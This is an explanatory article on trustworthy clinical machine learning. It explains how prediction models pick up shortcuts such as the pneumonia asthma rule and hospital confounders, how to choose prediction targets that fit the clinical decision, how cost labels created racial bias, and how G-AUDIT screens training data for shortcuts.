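# Trustworthy clinical machine learning: explaining what a model has learned and finding shortcuts before deployment

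## Why an accurate clinical model can still be unsafe

A clinical prediction model uses what a hospital has recorded about a patient, such as age, blood tests or a scan, to estimate a probability, such as that of having a disease or dying of it. Machine-learning models derive their rules from the records of past patients. Developers usually split those records into training data, which they use to fit the model, and test data, which they use to measure its performance afterwards. A good score on the test data is the usual evidence that a model works, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project on pneumonia.

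### The asthma rule

In the Cost-Effective Health Care project, pneumonia specialists and machine-learning researchers from the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University wanted to identify pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. Their main dataset covered 14,199 adults in 78 American hospitals, of whom about 11% died (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*). The team fitted eight kinds of model to 9,847 randomly chosen patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

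One of the eight was a rule learner, a program that produces if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives a typical example: if the patient is under 23 and the oxygen pressure in the blood is above 47.5, predict low risk. Anyone on the project could read such a rule and object to it. Rich Caruana, who trained neural networks for the project, later recounted in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that the program one night produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia.

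The project's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor in pneumonia, but they thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals admitted asthmatic patients immediately, often straight to intensive care, and people with asthma may also have noticed trouble breathing and sought help sooner. This care worked so well that asthmatics died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would have sent asthmatics home without the care that had lowered their risk of dying.

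Neural networks, which compute a prediction from hundreds or thousands of numerical weights, were more accurate than the rule learner. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that on one dataset a neural network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard statistical method that adds up one weighted contribution per finding. The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that the model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking.

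The team still set the networks aside. They could have addressed the asthma pattern by retraining a network without the asthmatic patients or deleting the asthma variable. But if the rule learner had picked up this pattern, the networks had surely picked it up too, along with others that nobody could see. For example, Caruana and colleagues suggest that if pregnant women with pneumonia also receive aggressive treatment, a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk and advise against admitting them. The team chose logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but it represented it with a single weight, which the team could set to zero or make positive. When Caruana's group reanalysed the data in 2015 with a readable model, they found similar patterns that the project had missed.

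That choice probably sacrificed less predictive performance than the gap between 0.86 and 0.77 suggests. Those figures match the results in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), which used a different and smaller group of patients (1,601 for training, 686 for testing). It also predicted severe complications and certain intensive-care admissions as well as death. Its logistic regression scored 0.829 with 800 training patients but only 0.774 with all 1,601, possibly because of how it selected variables. On the 14,199 inpatients, the networks scored only about 0.02 higher than logistic regression.

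### What the terms mean

A neural network of this kind is a black-box model, too complex for anyone to read directly. A person can read the full reasoning of a glass-box model, such as a short set of rules or an additive model drawn as one graph per feature. Developers who keep a black box can add a post hoc explanation, an account of the trained model produced by a separate method. Pathak, Gupta and Jain (2026) warn in *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* that these explanations can be both plausible and misleading.

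The label is the diagnosis or outcome that the model learns to predict. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but is not the medical signal that the developers want the model to use. It may not predict the label elsewhere. Some researchers call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to its handler's posture and expression.

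Many shortcuts arise from a confounder, a variable that creates an association between the input and the label because it is linked to both. The hospital is a common confounder because it affects both how a scan looks and how many of the scanned patients are ill. Shortcuts usually cause problems when there is a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on.

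Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients a well-calibrated model gives a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the outcome. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a model can rank patients well while overstating every risk twofold.

### Where shortcuts come from

**Hospital and scanner.** *SpurBreast* (Won, De Neve and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 100 patient, device and protocol features in a collection of breast MRI scans and found two dominant spurious signals, the strength of the scanner's magnet and the orientation of the image. In tissue slides, the hospital can be almost as easy to identify as the disease. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cites an experiment in which the internal features of UNI, a large pathology model, identified the source hospital with an AUC of 0.948 and the disease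 with an AUC of 0.982. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026) notes that pneumonia detection by chest X-ray models has varied substantially between hospital systems.

A model can learn to rely on marks and devices in an image instead of signs of the disease. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists several examples from earlier studies, including surgeons' ink on the skin around a lesion, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, and chest drains. Doctors insert a chest drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model can score highly by detecting the drain and then miss patients who haven't been treated yet.

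**Treatment already given.** Asthma is the standard example of treatment masking a risk, but treatment can also hide a risk completely. In an interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana imagined a hospital that gives a daily baby aspirin to every patient with certain kinds of heart disease. If staff always follow the policy, the records include no untreated patients with these conditions, so no model can learn from them what the risk would be without aspirin.

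A model can look accurate in testing but be unusable in practice if its inputs include information recorded after the event it predicts. In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025) predicted death in hospital from billing codes alone, and their logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.976. Some of the strongest predictors were codes for cardiac arrest, brain death and palliative care. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge, so they are not available when a prediction would be useful. Yet of 92 published models that predicted an outcome within the same admission, 37 used that admission's codes as inputs. Cooper and colleagues avoided this mistake in their pneumonia research by keeping length of stay and hospital costs out of the inputs and using them only as extra outputs for the network to predict during training.

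**Patient demographics.** Neural networks can predict a patient's race from several kinds of medical image in which human experts see no sign of it, according to earlier work that *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* reviews. If the training data records more disease in one group, a model can raise its estimate of disease for everyone in that group without finding any in the image.

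**Missing values.** The pneumonia database recorded both normal and missing results as zero. The 2015 model predicted lower risk for patients with a zero for blood urea nitrogen, a kidney measure. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for people who look healthy. If so, a missing result would reflect a doctor's judgement that the patient looked healthy, and a zero would lose that meaning in any hospital that orders the test for everyone.

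### Two hospitals and an AUC of 0.70

An invented example shows how much a shortcut can contribute to a score. Hospitals A and B each have 1,000 patients, of whom 400 are ill at A and 100 are ill at B. A model detects only which hospital produced the scan, so it assigns a risk of 0.40 to everyone at A and 0.10 to everyone at B.

Together the hospitals have 500 ill and 1,500 healthy patients, which makes 500 × 1,500 = 750,000 pairs of one ill and one healthy patient. The AUC is the share of these pairs in which the ill patient has the higher score, with each tie counting as half.

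| Ill patient at | Healthy patient at | Number of pairs | Credit per pair | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 400 × 900 = 360,000 | 1 | 360,000 |
| A | A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | ½ | 120,000 |
| B | B | 100 × 900 = 90,000 | ½ | 45,000 |
| B | A | 100 × 600 = 60,000 | 0 | 0 |

The credits add up to 525,000, so the AUC across both hospitals is 525,000 / 750,000 = 0.70. Within each hospital, every patient has the same score, so every pair is a tie and the AUC is 0.50. The model therefore cannot distinguish ill patients from well ones at the same hospital. It is still perfectly calibrated, because its scores match the proportion of patients who are ill, 40% at A and 10% at B.

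A random split into training and test data does not expose this problem. If the developers set aside 30% of the patients for testing, the test set will hold about 300 people from each hospital, roughly 120 of them ill at A and 30 at B. These are the same proportions as before, so the AUC is again about 0.70. Random splitting copies every association in the data into both parts, including the unwanted ones. The pneumonia project also split its patients at random, and the asthmatics in its test set had survived for the same reason as those in its training set, so testing would have confirmed the asthma rule.

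The problem appears when the model is tested within each hospital separately (a stratified evaluation) or at a new hospital. At a hospital C where 10% of patients are ill and the scanner is the same make as A's, a model that detects only the scanner would assign every patient a 40% risk, four times too high, and have an AUC of 0.50. If the illness rates at A and B were swapped, the pooled AUC would fall to 0.30, which is worse than guessing.

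Real models usually combine a shortcut with some genuine signal, which makes their overall score across all patients harder to interpret. In *Confounding factors and biases abound when predicting molecular biomarkers from histological images*, Dawood, Branson and colleagues (2026) studied models that infer a tumour's molecular traits from microscope images. The traits occur together so often that the models learned mixtures of them. The study used more than 8,000 patient samples from four cancer types, according to the University of Warwick's summary, *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*. Accuracy fell substantially within subgroups such as high-grade breast cancers. On some tasks the models scored just over 80%, while predictions based only on the tumour grade that pathologists already assign scored about 75%.

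### Why a shortcut is not simply an error

The patterns these models learned are real features of their data. Asthmatics in the pneumonia records did die less often, and patients at hospital A are ill more often. Caruana points out that an insurer forecasting deaths and costs should keep the asthma pattern, because the patients in its forecast will receive the usual care. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk without that care. If the doctor sent asthmatics home because the model predicted a low risk, they would lose the treatment that had kept their risk low.

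A regional planner dividing beds between hospitals A and B could use the two-hospital model's rates of 40% and 10%, at least while those rates hold. The model would not help a radiologist at A choose which scan to read first.

An association may exist in the data without the model using it, and *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* makes the same point about information that researchers can extract from a model's internal features. The 0.948 for hospital identity therefore shows that the information is available, but not whether any diagnosis depends on it. Removing the information may also remove legitimate signal, because hospital and scanner can correlate with disease severity or the reason for referral.

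No one knows how many clinical models rely on harmful shortcuts. Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are wrong for its purpose, but this is an experienced practitioner's impression, not a count. A count would be hard to make. *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging* (Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 173 papers published between 2010 and 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither test for shortcuts nor report on them.

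### The order of the work

The intended use determines which associations are harmful, so developers start by choosing a prediction target that fits the clinical decision. They then audit the training data and list the features that could serve as shortcuts. After building a glass-box model, or training a black box and trying to explain it, they test whether the trained model relies on any of the listed features. Models that answer questions about medical images need separate tests because they can sometimes guess the answer from the wording of the question. Once the developers know what the model relies on, they can repair it. Repair changes the model, so the hospital has to validate the repaired version on its own patients. Clinicians also have to find out whether explanations help them catch the model's errors before the hospital can decide whether to use the model.

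## Choosing a prediction target that fits the clinical decision

A prediction target is the quantity a model should estimate for a given patient at a given moment. Before developers open any data, they should write down who will see the prediction, when they will see it, and what they will do in response. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021) recommends the same order, first describing the information an ideal algorithm would give the decision-maker and then looking for something in the data that measures it.

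For the pneumonia project, the statement might be "Before admission, a doctor uses the patient's predicted risk of death to choose between a hospital bed and treatment at home." Every input must therefore be available before admission, and the predicted risk must be the one the patient would face at home. Timing also matters, because a sepsis alert adds little if it appears only after clinicians suspect sepsis.

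The developers then check the label against the statement. Death is a clear outcome and hospitals record it reliably, but the pneumonia database recorded it only for patients who received hospital care.

### Risk under usual care and risk without treatment

Let X stand for what is known about a patient at the time of prediction and Y for the outcome, with Y = 1 if the patient dies. A model trained in the ordinary way estimates the risk under usual care:

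P(Y = 1 | X = x)

This is the proportion of past patients with characteristics x who died, whatever treatment they received. As *From algorithms to action* (2024) puts it, such a model assumes that doctors will keep making the treatment decisions they always made. A doctor deciding whether to treat needs the risk without treatment:

P(Y(0) = 1 | X = x)

Y(0) is the outcome the patient would have if untreated, and Y(1) the outcome if treated. Write π(x) for the share of patients with characteristics x who received the treatment. If doctors' choices among these patients had nothing to do with their prognosis, then

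P(Y = 1 | x) = π(x) × P(Y(1) = 1 | x) + (1 − π(x)) × P(Y(0) = 1 | x)

Suppose a treatment lowers the risk of death from 20% to 5% and 90% of patients get it. The risk under usual care is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 20% = 6.5%. A doctor who reads 6.5% as the risk without treatment underestimates the true risk of 20% by a factor of about three. The error grows with the benefit of the treatment and with the share of patients who receive it.

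A patient's estimated risk can differ widely depending on how the prediction target accounts for later treatment. Van Geloven, Swanson and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction meets causal inference*, analysed 2,045 Dutch patients starting dialysis, some of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they estimated a 43% chance of dying within ten years if transplants continued at the usual rate, and 59–62% if nobody received one. The chance of dying within ten years before getting a transplant was 34%. A paper could report any of these figures as "ten-year mortality". The model used only age and type of dialysis, and the researchers meant it as an illustration, not a clinical tool.

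The same ambiguity affects QRISK3, which predicts a person's ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Its developers left out people who were already taking statins but ignored statins that people started later. A doctor who reads the score as the risk without statins will therefore underestimate that risk and may fail to prescribe them. *Treatment Drop-in* (Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia, 2021) describes this as a general problem with models that guide treatment.

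### Estimating the risk without treatment

Developers can estimate the untreated risk from historical records only under three assumptions. One is exchangeability, which means that the analysis adjusts for the factors that influenced both the treatment decision and the outcome. If doctors prescribe a drug only in mild cases and the records don't capture severity, the drug will look better than it is. No statistical test on the data can confirm exchangeability, so developers have to ask the clinicians what they based their treatment decisions on.

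Consistency means that a patient's outcome without treatment would be the same in an imagined world where nobody is treated as in the real one. It fails if people behave differently once they know no treatment is available.

Positivity means that every kind of patient the model covers includes some who went untreated. The pneumonia database contains nobody treated at home, so it fails this condition completely for the admission decision, and more data of the same kind would not help.

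When the assumptions are plausible, developers can reweight the untreated patients. If 80% of a group received treatment, each untreated member counts five times, representing themselves and four treated members. When treatment can start later, the weights must also account for changes in each patient's condition, because those changes influence doctors' decisions to treat. Van Geloven's team used data on other illnesses, body mass index and blood calcium, recorded every six months.

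If the assumptions fail, developers have four main options, and none is free.

Excluding treated patients is easy, but it leaves a selected group of patients whom doctors thought either well enough to go without treatment or too ill to benefit from it. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models that predict death in patients on dialysis. For three models, the developers excluded patients who later received transplants. For five, they stopped following patients at transplant without explaining how this changed the meaning of the predicted risk. For another five, they did not report how they handled transplants.

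Developers can **model the treatment** by including it as a variable and setting it to "none" when predicting. They still need exchangeability, and must also model the treatment's effect correctly. Taking the size of the effect from randomised trials can reduce the dependence on past treatment choices, an approach that Sperrin and colleagues call pragmatic and promising.

A randomised trial makes treated and untreated patients comparable by design. *A tutorial on individualized treatment effect prediction from randomized trials* (2021) explains how to use trial data to predict a patient's risk with and without treatment and take the difference. But Caruana and colleagues point out that randomising care just to get cleaner training data is usually unethical. For example, it would be unethical to send asthmatic patients with pneumonia home at random to find out how many would die.

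The developers can restrict the model to predictions that its data support, such as deaths among admitted patients. For the pneumonia data, this is the only one of the four options that needs no further information. It works only if the hospital enforces the restriction.

### Cost as a stand-in for need

A label can also measure the wrong thing. US health systems run care-management programmes that give extra nursing and appointments to patients with complex needs, and many use commercial algorithms to select those patients. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one such algorithm at a large academic hospital, using data from 2013 to 2015. They had its inputs, its scores and the label its developers chose, along with the health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme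 if their risk score was above the 97th percentile, and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. A count of diagnoses can miss illness that no doctor has recorded, but Black patients also had worse laboratory results and blood pressure readings. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. In the simulation, the Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

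The algorithm did not use race as an input. It predicted each patient's total medical costs in the following year, about equally well for Black and White patients. In the top 5% of scores, costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But Black patients had costs $1,801 a year lower than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, which the researchers link to poorer access to care, lower trust in the health system and discrimination. An accurate forecast of cost therefore understated Black patients' need, and checking calibration against cost could not have revealed this. A Brookings article uses the term "label choice bias" for this kind of gap between the ideal prediction target and the actual one.

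To see how much the label mattered, Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models in the same way on different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic conditions. The model trained on conditions was somewhat worse at finding expensive patients. Its highest-risk group accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% for the model trained on cost. The models performed similarly on the other outcomes.

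According to Autor's (2025) MIT lecture slides, *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions*, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. Using a label that combined health with cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The doctors who made the final enrolment decisions corrected little of the disparity. Of the patients they enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been selected at random.

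The health systems wanted to find the patients who would benefit most from the programme, and they assumed that these were the patients with the greatest needs. Changing the label from cost to illness gives a better measure of need, but it does not test whether the patients with the greatest needs benefit most.

### Predictions that make themselves true

Once doctors act on a model, they change the outcomes that the hospital will later use to judge it. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. The hospital decides to treat those with the best chance of surviving six months, as predicted by a model that uses the tumour's growth rate. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the model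 gives them a lower chance of survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds treatment from the patients who would benefit from it.

The following numbers are invented. The hospital used to treat everyone, but now it treats only patients whose predicted survival is above 50%, which means only those with slow-growing tumours.

| Tumour | Patients | Alive at six months, old policy | Alive at six months, new policy |
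|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing | 1,000 | 600 | 600 |
| Fast-growing | 1,000 | 400 | 200 |

With only two possible scores, the AUC is the average of the proportion of survivors who had slow-growing tumours and the proportion of deceased patients who had fast-growing ones. Under the old policy it is (600/1,000 + 600/1,000) / 2 = 0.60. Under the new policy it is (600/800 + 800/1,200) / 2 = 0.71. The model's AUC rises even though the new policy leads to 200 more deaths.

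A model's AUC can also fall because doctors use the model to help patients. Suppose a model separates 1,000 patients with a 40% risk of death from 1,000 with a 10% risk, and doctors start treating the high-risk group. If treatment lowers that group's risk to 15%, it prevents 250 deaths, but the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.56. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might switch the model off.

The mathematical result holds under specific conditions. The model uses one feature with two values, and the mix of patients stays the same. The hospital previously treated everyone or no one, and now treats only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome exceeds a threshold. If the treatment makes that outcome more likely in both groups, the AUC rises after deployment. The new policy does harm if it withdraws treatment from a group that benefits or gives it to a group that the treatment hurts.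 Leaving aside cases in which outcomes do not change, this gives eight combinations:

| Patients the new policy treats | Past policy | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |
| Those at high risk of a bad outcome | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Those likely to have a good outcome | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
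| Those likely to have a good outcome | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The conditions do not include the model's accuracy on historical data, so even excellent results at other hospitals would not protect against a harmful policy. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1, and these did not require treatment effects to differ strongly between groups. They leave continuous features and mixed past policies to future work. Most hospitals already treat some patients and not others, so few could read the answer directly from the table.

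Calibration is more informative here than AUC. The researchers prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, then for each group either the treatment did not change or the change made no difference to outcomes. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration, but it matters whether outcomes were better or worse than predicted. In the radiotherapy example, the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and only 20% survived. Other changes at the hospital could produce a similar gap, so the researchers prefer a trial that gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients.

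### When ordinary prediction is enough

Some researchers think the causal critique goes too far. In *Precision psychiatry*, Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025) reply to an article that called non-causal prediction models potentially futile or even harmful. They argue that a model can identify people likely to do badly under current care, and clinicians can then offer them extra treatment or support known to work on average. Their example is OxMIV, which estimates the one-year risk of violent offending among people with severe mental illness. Clinicians can respond to a high score with more frequent follow-up or treatment for substance misuse.

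This reply is right for decisions that add to usual care. If patients will still receive the care that similar patients received in the past, their risk under that care is the relevant baseline. This risk is also useful for telling patients what to expect, planning bed capacity and selecting trial participants. However, a low risk under usual care does not justify taking that care away, as the asthma rule would have done. Nor can doctors use this risk alone to choose between two treatments, and Seyedsalehi and colleagues agree that this choice requires causal methods. Even when a decision adds care, high-risk patients may not benefit much from it.

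They also object on practical grounds that causal predictions depend on assumptions nobody can test. These predictions are hard to validate because no patient is ever observed both with and without the same treatment. A developer who only needs to flag patients for extra help would take on these difficulties for little gain.

### Questions for a reviewer

- Who will see the prediction, at what point, and what will they do differently if it is high or low?
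- What had to happen for the label to enter the records? Did someone have to order a test, make a diagnosis or send a bill, and is that less likely for some groups?
- Among patients with the same score, do different groups look equally ill on a more direct measure than the label?
- Which treatments could change the outcome after the prediction, how many past patients received them, and how did the developers handle each one?
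- Could a low score lead anyone to withhold care that past patients received? If so, what evidence is there about patients who went without it?
- If the model claims to predict untreated risk, have the clinicians who made the treatment decisions confirmed that the data include their reasons?
- If the model helps patients, should its AUC rise or fall, and which patient outcomes will the hospital track alongside it?

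## Auditing the training data for possible shortcuts

Once developers have chosen a label, they can look for shortcuts before they train any clinical model. Most of this audit needs only metadata, the recorded details about each patient and file. Auditors test which details predict the label and whether a model could recover them from its inputs. They also check that no patient appears in both the training and test data.

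### Listing the attributes

The audit starts with a list of every recorded attribute of the patient, site, device and workflow, including those not intended as model inputs. The list also includes file properties, because they often reveal where an image came from.

| Kind | Examples |
|---|---|
| Patient | Age, sex, ethnicity, body mass index, insurance |
| Site | Hospital, department, clinical specialty |
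| Device | Scanner make and model, software version, magnet strength |
| Workflow | Order priority, time between order and scan, technician, tests that nobody ordered |
| File | Image width and height, folder, source collection, patient number |

A clinician should then mark which attributes the model may use, before anyone sees the results. Age is a real risk factor for heart attack, so a model may use it. The priority of an X-ray order mostly reflects how worried the doctor already was, so a model that relies on it gives the doctor little new information. Statistics can't make this distinction, because both attributes predict the label.

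### Predicting the label from metadata alone

The second step is to train a simple model on the metadata, with no image or signal, and measure its AUC on patients it has not seen. If the metadata contains no information about the label, the AUC will be close to 0.5.

In *Transfer learning for predicting acute myocardial infarction using electrocardiograms*, Nyström, Björkelund and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to predict heart attacks within 30 days in patients who came to eight Swedish hospitals with chest pain. Their best network reached an AUC of 0.85, but it could have relied on which electrocardiogram machine was used, if some machines recorded more heart attacks than others. To check, the researchers trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, on machine details such as software version, location and cart number. Its AUC was 0.495, where 0.5 is no better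 than guessing. The test data covered 12,743 visits and about 740 heart attacks, so chance alone would rarely move this figure by more than about 0.02. The team could therefore rule out a shortcut based on these machine details, but not one based on details it hadn't included.

An older study of 23,602 hip X-rays, *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019), found the opposite. A model using hospital-process attributes, such as the scanner, the department and the order's priority, predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89. A network that used only the image reached 0.78, and adding the image to the process attributes did not improve the prediction. Networks could also identify the scanner model from the image with an AUC of 1.00.

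Auditors should decide in advance what AUC is too high when an attribute with no diagnostic content is used to predict the label. In *Label leakage through file headers*, Toufah, Saad and El Hafidi (2026) set this limit at 0.60 and checked six public mammography datasets. They describe the limit as a screening rule, not a natural boundary. In their data, an attribute unrelated to the label would be very unlikely to reach it by chance.

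In one dataset, KAU-BCMD, the dimensions of the image file alone separated suspicious mammograms from normal ones with an average AUC of 0.979, because no image size occurred in both groups. Developers usually resize all images before training, which removes this difference. But after resizing, four crude measures of contrast and sharpness still gave an AUC of 0.85. Toufah and colleagues did not see how the files were made, but they would expect this pattern if someone had exported or cropped the two groups differently.

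Their results also show why auditors should repeat the check on several random splits. In one part of another dataset, CBIS-DDSM, image dimensions scored only 0.56 on the official test split, which had 37 images in their copy, but averaged 0.69 over 20 random splits.

A study can continue when a legitimate attribute predicts the label, but that attribute's performance sets a minimum standard for the model. In the Chinese Mammography Database (CMMD), age alone predicted malignancy with an AUC of 0.68. An image model tested on that dataset needs an AUC above 0.68 before its score is evidence that it uses anything in the image beyond the patient's age.

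### How G-AUDIT measures the risk

An attribute can act as a shortcut only if it predicts the label and the model can recover it from the input. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration introduced G-AUDIT, which measures both conditions, in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025). *npj Digital Medicine* published the method in 2026.

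Let A be an attribute, such as the hospital, Y the label and X the model's input, such as an image. The utility of A is the amount of information it gives about the label, which G-AUDIT measures as mutual information:

MI(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

H(Y) is the entropy of the label, −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), which measures how uncertain the label is before the attribute is known. H(Y | A) is the average uncertainty that remains once the attribute is known. In the earlier example of two hospitals with illness rates of 40% and 10%, the overall rate is 25%, so H(Y) is 0.811 bits. Within the hospitals, the entropies are 0.971 and 0.469 bits, which average 0.720. The utility of knowing the hospital is therefore 0.811 − 0.720 = 0.091 bits.

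G-AUDIT rescales the result so that 1 means complete information, and corrects for attributes with many values, which can look informative by chance. On this scale, the hospital's utility would be about 0.1. Even this low utility was enough for an AUC of 0.70 without any medical signal.

Detectability is how well a model can predict the attribute A from the input X. The auditors divide the dataset into several parts, train a network on all but one to predict A from X, and apply it to the remaining part. They repeat this until every record has a prediction, Â, from a network that did not train on it. They then measure detectability as the mutual information between the true and predicted attribute, MI(A; Â), rescaled in the same way.

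This measurement can be misleading when the disease affects how the image looks. If most patients at hospital A are ill, a network can guess the hospital by recognising the illness, even if the scans from both hospitals are otherwise identical. *Data AUDIT* (Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues, 2023), which describes an earlier version of the method, demonstrated this by randomly labelling some unaltered skin images as having an artefact, more often when the lesion was malignant. Networks trained to find this nonexistent artefact performed well above chance.

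The solution is to measure detectability among patients with the same label. The 2023 version used conditional mutual information:

CMI(Â; A | Y) = H(Â | Y) − H(Â | A, Y)

For the non-existent artefact, the result was statistically indistinguishable from zero. G-AUDIT instead trains a separate network for each value of the label, so that signs of the disease help little in predicting the attribute.

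The correction would cause errors where the inputs influence the label, as when a patient's condition affects whether they die. Suppose that injury and infection are unrelated among all patients but both can be fatal. Among those who died, patients without injuries are more likely to have had an infection, so restricting the analysis to deaths creates an association between the two. For such data, G-AUDIT measures detectability across all patients.

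The auditors then plot utility against detectability. The main candidates for shortcuts are attributes that score high on both and that clinicians have not marked as legitimate. Pavlak and colleagues tested this reasoning by adding artificial marks to skin images. Among marks with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger drops in AUC when the researchers reversed the marks' association with malignancy.

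Since neither score translates directly into lost performance, G-AUDIT includes an optional calibration with a synthetic attribute:

1. Add an obvious mark to the data, such as a watermark in a fixed position, and make it match the label exactly.
2. Weaken the match by flipping the mark in randomly chosen records, and train a clinical model at each level of utility.
3. Test each model on data with the same association as in training, and again on data where the association is completely reversed.
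4. Find the drop in AUC at the utility of the real attribute.

The drop is roughly an upper limit on the loss to expect at a new hospital. The mark is easier to detect than most real attributes, and a real association is more likely to weaken or disappear than to reverse completely, which is the worst case.

### Results for skin images

Drenkow and colleagues applied G-AUDIT to the ISIC 2019 collection of 25,331 skin images, with malignancy as the label. They left out images with missing attributes.

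| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Location on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year, height and width have the highest scores in both columns. They have nothing to do with cancer, but they can indicate which camera or clinic an image came from. ISIC 2019 combines several collections, so its clinics probably differed in both their equipment and their share of malignant lesions, which would explain the high utility. Detectability is probably high because a camera affects the colour, sharpness and compression of the whole image, whereas a close-up of a lesion contains few clues to the patient's age or sex. The researchers resized every image to the same dimensions before training, so the networks were not detecting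 the original height and width directly. For attributes with this much utility, the calibration gave a worst-case loss of about 0.2 AUC.

Age has some utility, but it is hard to detect and is a real risk factor for skin cancer. Skin colour is easier to detect than age, but its utility is zero, so using it would not help a model predict malignancy in this dataset. The model could still be less accurate for some skin colours, for example if the training data contained too few examples of them, but G-AUDIT does not test for that.

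Another audit covered 5,201 excerpts from medical records, where the task was to identify language that stigmatises patients. Here too, the clinical setting outranked patient traits, with specialty having higher utility than the patient's race or sex for two of the three types of language studied. But specialty and demographics can overlap. About 95% of the paediatric patients in these records were Black, so a model that recognises paediatric notes could still perform differently by race.

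### Missing values in intensive care

The third audit covered 34,386 intensive-care records from MIMIC-III, a public database, with death as the label. Many of the most detectable attributes were missing values. For example, the dataset records a missing temperature as a negative number, so any model can easily detect that it is missing. Ventilator use and treatment with drugs that raise blood pressure were also highly detectable.

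As with the blood tests in the pneumonia database, the association between a missing value and death may change at a hospital where doctors order tests differently. In the calibration, the estimated worst-case loss for some attributes was as high as 0.2 AUC. Treatments are harder to classify as shortcuts, because a patient on a ventilator is usually more severely ill. Clinicians have to decide whether the model should use that information.

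### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

High detectability also complicates claims that a network has discovered something new in medical images. In 2024, Brandon Hill, Frances Koback and Peter Schilling deliberately trained networks to predict implausible traits from knee X-rays, including whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. They used more than 25,000 images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a US research project, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* gives AUCs of 0.73 for avoiding beer and 0.63 for avoiding refried beans.

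Networks that predicted what people eat or drink from knee X-rays relied on confounders, such as differences between X-ray machines and the markers used at each clinical site, rather than on any sign of diet in the knee, according to Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*. Members of the same group had already identified the clinical centre from knee X-rays with over 95% accuracy in Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024), *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*. If diets differ between the regions that the centres serve, a network that recognises the centre can predict diet better than chance. The team had little success removing such cues. Hill said that when they stopped a network from learning one cue, it learned another that it had not used before.

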